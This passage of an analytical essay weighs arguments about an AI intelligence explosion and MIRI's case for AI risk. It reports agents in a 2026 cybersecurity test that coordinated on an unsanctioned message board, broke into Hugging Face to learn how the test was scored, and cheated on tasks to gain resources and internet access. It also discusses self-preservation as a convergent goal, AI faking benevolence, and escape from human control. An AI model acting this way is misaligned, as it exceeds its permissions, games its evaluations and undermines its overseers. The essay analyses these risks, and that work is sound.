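One unit of time is how long the AI, at its starting ability, would need to repeat all the work that went into making it. With a b of 1.1, takeoff is very fast if that unit is a week, but takes a century if it is ten years.

We can't tell from the fossil record whether b is 0.9 or 1.1. Yudkowsky thinks the record shows ability growing linearly or slightly faster, but he also thinks natural selection probably came to favor intelligence more strongly. Suppose ability grew as time to the power 1.2, while the total selection for intelligence grew as time to the power 1.5. Then b is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, which is too low for a runaway.

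Yudkowsky partly answers this by pointing out that a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population, and needs roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population size. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, that is about 768 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny benefits, few of them would have spread. This is a good argument against returns that fell sharply, but it doesn't rule out 0.8. It is also about reproductive success, and nobody knows how to convert that, or brain size, into skill at AI research.

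### Hanson's objections

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. Hanson also expected rapid change, but he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. From earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry, he estimated that after the next one the world economy would double every week to month.

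Hanson thinks a mind's ability comes mostly from a great many small skills and pieces of knowledge, and that its overall architecture makes only a modest difference. If so, a single insight would not put one AI far ahead. He also argues that better algorithms tend to follow better hardware, because faster computers let people try more ideas. He credits humanity's success largely to culture, since people could pass on what they learned and other animals mostly could not. On that view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of how much improving a single mind would achieve.

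Yudkowsky answers that better minds matter more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. He also cites improvements in chess software, as the 2012 chapter does. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue and used about a fifth of the computing power. But its programmers had years of access to better computers for testing their ideas. The chimpanzee argument is less convincing, because a human who grew up without language or culture couldn't do a scientist's work either.

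Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson prefers to extend patterns that people have measured, and distrusts new abstractions such as returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky replies that everyone picks a different pattern. Kurzweil extends Moore's law, Hanson uses past economic transitions, and one online skeptic used prophecies of a new world, all of which had failed. Yudkowsky also argues that past patterns depended on human brains staying much the same, which an intelligence explosion would change.

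Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depends mainly on high returns, because if growth is fast enough, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. He expected AI projects to be too different to share their improvements easily, but he conceded that open-source chess programs had advanced quickly by sharing, which moved him toward Hanson's view.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and after three days it surpassed the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple general method could quickly overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that one board game is little evidence of how much detail a general intelligence needs.

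The evidence from large language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models use one general architecture for a huge range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they learn from an enormous store of human writing, and several companies have built similar ones at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). Chalmers had based his argument for an intelligence explosion on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in a machine's intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. Thorstad points out that this has to stay true through a very long series of increases, so evidence that it holds near today's level, or for a few steps beyond it, is not enough. In the model above,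 b might be 1.2 now and 0.7 by the time AI is ten times as capable, and runaway growth would then slow to ordinary growth.

His reasons for expecting something like this include physical limits, bottlenecks and the tendency for good ideas to become harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured that tendency in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) and found that keeping Moore's law going had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

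But a runaway is possible even when ideas get harder to find. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold while research effort rose eighteenfold, which corresponds to a b of nearly 5. If research ability had risen in step with transistor counts, chip design would easily have run away. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates correspond to a b of only about a third. Whether AI research would run away depends on which of these it resembles, and for how long.

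Yudkowsky replies to this kind of worry that we know of no reason why building better minds would suddenly become much harder just as machines reach the human level. That seems right, but Thorstad's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in difficulty. Gradually declining returns would be enough, and the report offers much less argument against those.

### Software without more computers

The fastest takeoffs require software to keep improving without waiting for new chips. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this "software-only singularity" in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In this scenario, AIs use a fixed supply of computers ever more efficiently, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months.

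Fixed computing power makes the condition for a runaway stricter, because experiments still take computer time. Suppose the pace then rises only as I^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The model becomes dP/dt = P^(ab), and growth runs away only if ab is above 1. If a is 0.5, b must be above 2.

Economists have struggled to measure this. In "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model. Researchers could largely make up for a lack of computers in the first version, but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

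Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the latest evidence favors the optimists about software, though not decisively, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first step has proved much stronger than he expected. On the second, he says a doubling of speed without a computing bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but bottlenecks could still appear later.

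Some past software progress may also have depended on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. An AI with fixed computing power could not count on such gains. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

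Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI could take over the work of filtering data, but greater intelligence would not let it produce more human writing. The experiment used far less computing power than a leading model needs, so the balance between data and design may be different for leading models.

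### The acceleration in 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier speed is the most direct evidence so far, but it is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

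A doubling in the speed of AI progress could be the start of runaway acceleration or a one-time gain. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, thinks the gain was one-time. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-time gain from the same kind of training, Anthropic was catching up, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research had little to do with it. That would fit Hanson's view that innovations spread between rivals.

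Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this reading some support. The research group found that progress on three of its four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on this setting.

OpenAI then released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

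AI need not have caused this striking change. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. This explanation seems at least as likely as a feedback loop. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out.

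Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices did not show OpenAI's break, and in December METR hypothesized that this was because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

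People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about what it implies. In the debate with Patel, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that the other weaknesses of current AI would disappear fairly quickly afterward. The evidence supports an acceleration at some companies, but one doubling is too little to show whether returns will hold up over the many more doublings that Kokotajlo's forecast requires.

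### MIRI's view now

MIRI still takes a rapid takeoff seriously but relies on it less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, describe AIs building smarter AIs as one way to reach superintelligence. They consider the path and the date hard to predict but are much more confident about the outcome. In the book's main story, an AI escapes human control and does enormous damage before it makes itself superintelligent.

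Showing that b is below 1 would therefore do less to refute their case, since steady progress by human researchers could also produce a machine too capable to control. Speed still affects how much warning people would get. The international agreement MIRI proposed in November 2025 would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, because a limit on computing power would become less effective if software kept improving.

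## Why the outcome depends on the machine's goals

MIRI's main worry is what the machines would do with their abilities, so its concern does not depend on knowing how fast takeoff would be. In the 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that intelligence gives power, that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and that becoming smarter would not give it better goals. They conclude that a machine may destroy what humans value, as a side effect, unless someone builds it to preserve those things.

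### Power and what a machine would do with it

In the FAQ on MIRI's site, Muehlhauser answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun or a lot of money by saying that intelligence produced both. In the chapter, he and Salamon compare people facing superintelligence to apes watching humans invent farming, guns and planes. The machines would have no reason to bargain, since they could make better versions of anything people offered.

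Hanson's point about culture applies here too, since no individual invented the airplane without building on earlier work. But a superintelligence could start with humanity's written knowledge, so his point seems a weak reason for comfort.

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that almost any final goal would give an AI reason to pursue the same four aims: self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. These are called convergent instrumental goals. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It will prove none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will prove fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to keep the one it has. Greater intelligence would help it prove more, and so would extra computers and electricity. None of this requires greed or a fear of death.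 The AI would have the same four aims if its goal were curing malaria or making paperclips.

How far an AI would go to acquire resources depends on its goal. An AI whose goal is to produce one proof by Friday has little use for a power station. Even an AI whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible might do better to buy electricity than to seize it, as long as people could fight back. The argument that an AI would seize resources is strongest for a machine with an open-ended goal and enough power to take them at little risk.

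Muehlhauser and Salamon follow Bostrom in holding that intelligence can serve any goal. The theorem-proving AI might understand moral philosophy, but it would judge a proposal to become kinder by how many theorems it would prove as a result. Yudkowsky once thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was bad. MIRI (2024) recounts in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe.

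Such a machine would not need to be hostile to harm people. Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

### What a controlled explosion could bring

Both texts also predict enormous benefits if the goals are right. In the FAQ, Muehlhauser mentions cures for diseases, much longer lives, world peace and an end to shortages of food and energy. A superintelligence could also reduce other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. In the chapter, he and Salamon argue that ordinary economic growth might eventually bring many of the same discoveries, but that a Friendly AI could make them much sooner. They treat curing cancer as a problem of being smart enough to work out how.

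The hopes and the fears both depend on intelligence giving power. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could cure cancer quickly, because clinical trials take years, has some reason to doubt the fastest disaster stories too. But destroying things is usually easier than curing diseases. MIRI still takes the benefits seriously, and says in the 2024 update that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

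### Why goals are hard to specify

Muehlhauser doubts that people could safely rely on confining a superintelligence or adding constraints to it, because they would have to outthink it. That leaves its goals as the way to make it safe. He expects trouble there from what he calls "literalness", meaning that a machine follows the mechanisms its designers gave it, even if they hoped for something else. If they tell it to maximize human happiness, it might find that the easiest way is to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Telling it to avoid harm leads to similar problems. If harm means pain, the machine could remove people's ability to feel pain, and if harm means thwarted desires, it could change the desires.

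Leaving out one value could spoil the result. Muehlhauser suggests that a machine without a humanlike taste for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it across the solar system. Copying today's values exactly could also be a mistake, as copying the ancient Greeks' values would have been. Yudkowsky's proposed solution, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have an AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and act on the wishes that people would then share. Muehlhauser notes the worry that there might be no coherent set of such wishes.

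Another approach is to let the machine learn morality from thousands of examples that people have rated. Muehlhauser objects that people disagree about the ratings, and that lessons from today's world may not apply in a world that superintelligence has transformed. The machine might also learn the wrong lesson. He illustrates this with a program that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed their tests but failed on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

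The tank story, which Muehlhauser calls a parable, is probably not true. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen looked for its source and found many contradictory versions. In some the program learned to recognize the weather, in others the time of day, and in one the way the film had been developed. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research that had in fact avoided this mistake.

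Programs can make this kind of error, though. Branwen describes one from 2016 that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, although its creators had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. He thinks the tank story exaggerates the problem of biased data, and that AI pursuing the wrong objective is a bigger risk. Muehlhauser's main worry is also AI pursuing the wrong objective, and it doesn't depend on the tank story.

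### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Muehlhauser's claim that a superintelligent machine "will act only on precise specifications of rules and values" would poorly describe the leading AI systems of 2026. A language model asked how to make a lonely grandmother happy will suggest things like visiting more often, not brain surgery, even though nobody gave it a rigorous definition of happiness. It learned what people usually mean from an enormous amount of writing.

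Years before these models existed, critics made the related objection that a machine confused enough to think people wanted a permanent drug-induced high would be too confused to take over the world. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, this didn't persuade Yudkowsky because he expected the machine to understand the protests and to know that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake. He thought it would carry on anyway, because it had the goal they gave it and no separate goal of doing what they meant.

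The distinction is sound, but the difficulty has changed. MIRI's early writers imagined programmers putting a goal into a simple AI that did not yet understand human values and would keep that goal as it grew. Language models learn about human values first, so developers can train a model to be honest when it already has a good grasp of what honesty is, which is easier than defining honesty in code.

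It is still hard to find out which goal training has produced. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high marks will give the same answers as long as helpful answers get high marks. Muehlhauser anticipated part of this problem in the FAQ, warning that a weak AI with bad goals might fake benevolence until it was strong. He also wrote that an AI made with neural networks or reinforcement learning may have no "slot" for a goal, and that its eventual goal may be very difficult to predict. Developers use both methods to make today's models, and this passage has held up much better than the one on literalness.

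### Agents that broke out of a test

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

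*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) treats the break-in as part of a larger pattern, citing Patel's account of groups of agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

This is good evidence that AI systems can seek access and resources nobody meant them to have in order to complete an ordinary task. It also fits the worry about training, since agents that had learned to pursue high scores would try to find out how the scoring worked. But it doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, let alone one that would survive self-improvement. Learning how a test is scored is a narrow aim, and agents in a hacking exercise might have overestimated what was allowed.

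The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. According to Patel, the agents investigated their own mortality but also sacrificed themselves for others. That could make sense if many copies shared a goal and no single copy mattered much. But if self-preservation and self-sacrifice both fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it.

### Hanson's comment on the chapter

Hanson thought that Muehlhauser and Salamon had mistaken an old problem for a new one. In his published reply, which a LessWrong post reprints as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, he describes three long trends. Human capacity has grown, its growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when capacity has changed faster. People therefore see more change within a lifetime than their ancestors did, and have more reason to dislike the values of younger, more powerful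 generations. Hanson quotes the chapter's warning about AI, inserting the word "descendants", and says it matters little whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat".

Muehlhauser and Salamon want to pass on values far more reliably than parents ever have. They propose an AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and they want to delay capability research until such a design is ready. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism" because it would sacrifice growth in capacity to keep control of values, much as political totalitarians sacrifice economic growth to keep control of society. He doubts that the plan would work, because transparent designs would have to be among the first efficient kinds of AI. Every team would also have to choose good values, or else the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He is wary of concentrating that much power, though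 he concedes that the idea deserves consideration.

The person who posted the comment replies on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf that people could call a computer virus their descendant too, but that wouldn't be a reason to treat it like a child. Builders also shape an AI's values whichever design they choose, so choosing a friendly design is no more like brainwashing than choosing an unfriendly one. One commenter adds that younger generations of humans have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders. This difference matters most because Muehlhauser and Salamon think the default outcome of advanced AI is human extinction.

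Hanson's doubts about the remedy have held up better than his comparison with generations. The leading AI systems are not transparent, and several companies are building them. Muehlhauser and Salamon also suggest that a Friendly AI with a large enough lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one, which is very close to the control that Hanson feared.

### From Friendly AI to a halt

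The chapter's remedy is "differential intellectual progress", which means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. For AI, this means solving safety problems before capability problems, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that we may not get a second chance if it isn't.

A fast takeoff would make this more urgent. Suppose researchers need five years of work with human-level AI to learn how to make its successors safe. If takeoff lasts twenty years, they can finish that work and learn from failures that do limited damage. If it lasts six months, they have to do nearly all the work beforehand, on weaker systems that may not behave the same way. AI could also speed up the safety research, but people would then have to judge an AI's advice on how to control AI.

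MIRI first tried to advance the safety side. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in such risks, and in 2013 turned to technical research on the theory of how an ideal agent should reason. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very different from what people would build if they thought about safety from the beginning. Large language models are less of a patchwork, but nobody designed them from the start to be safe either.

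MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy research program in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI then cut back its research and in 2023 turned to public communication and policy. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says that safety research across the field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had also become somewhat more hopeful about politics, because policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected.

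MIRI's failure is limited evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in time. One commenter on the strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still what the institute did best in the longer run.

A halt would serve the same aim as the 2012 remedy by holding capability back. MIRI (2025) repeats the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and proposes an international agreement to prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect today's researchers to solve the problem in the extra time. They would rather find ways to make humans smarter first and leave the problem to those smarter humans.

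Hanson's worry about power applies to this plan too, since governments would have to stop every team in the world. Soares evidently thinks the alternative is worse. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.
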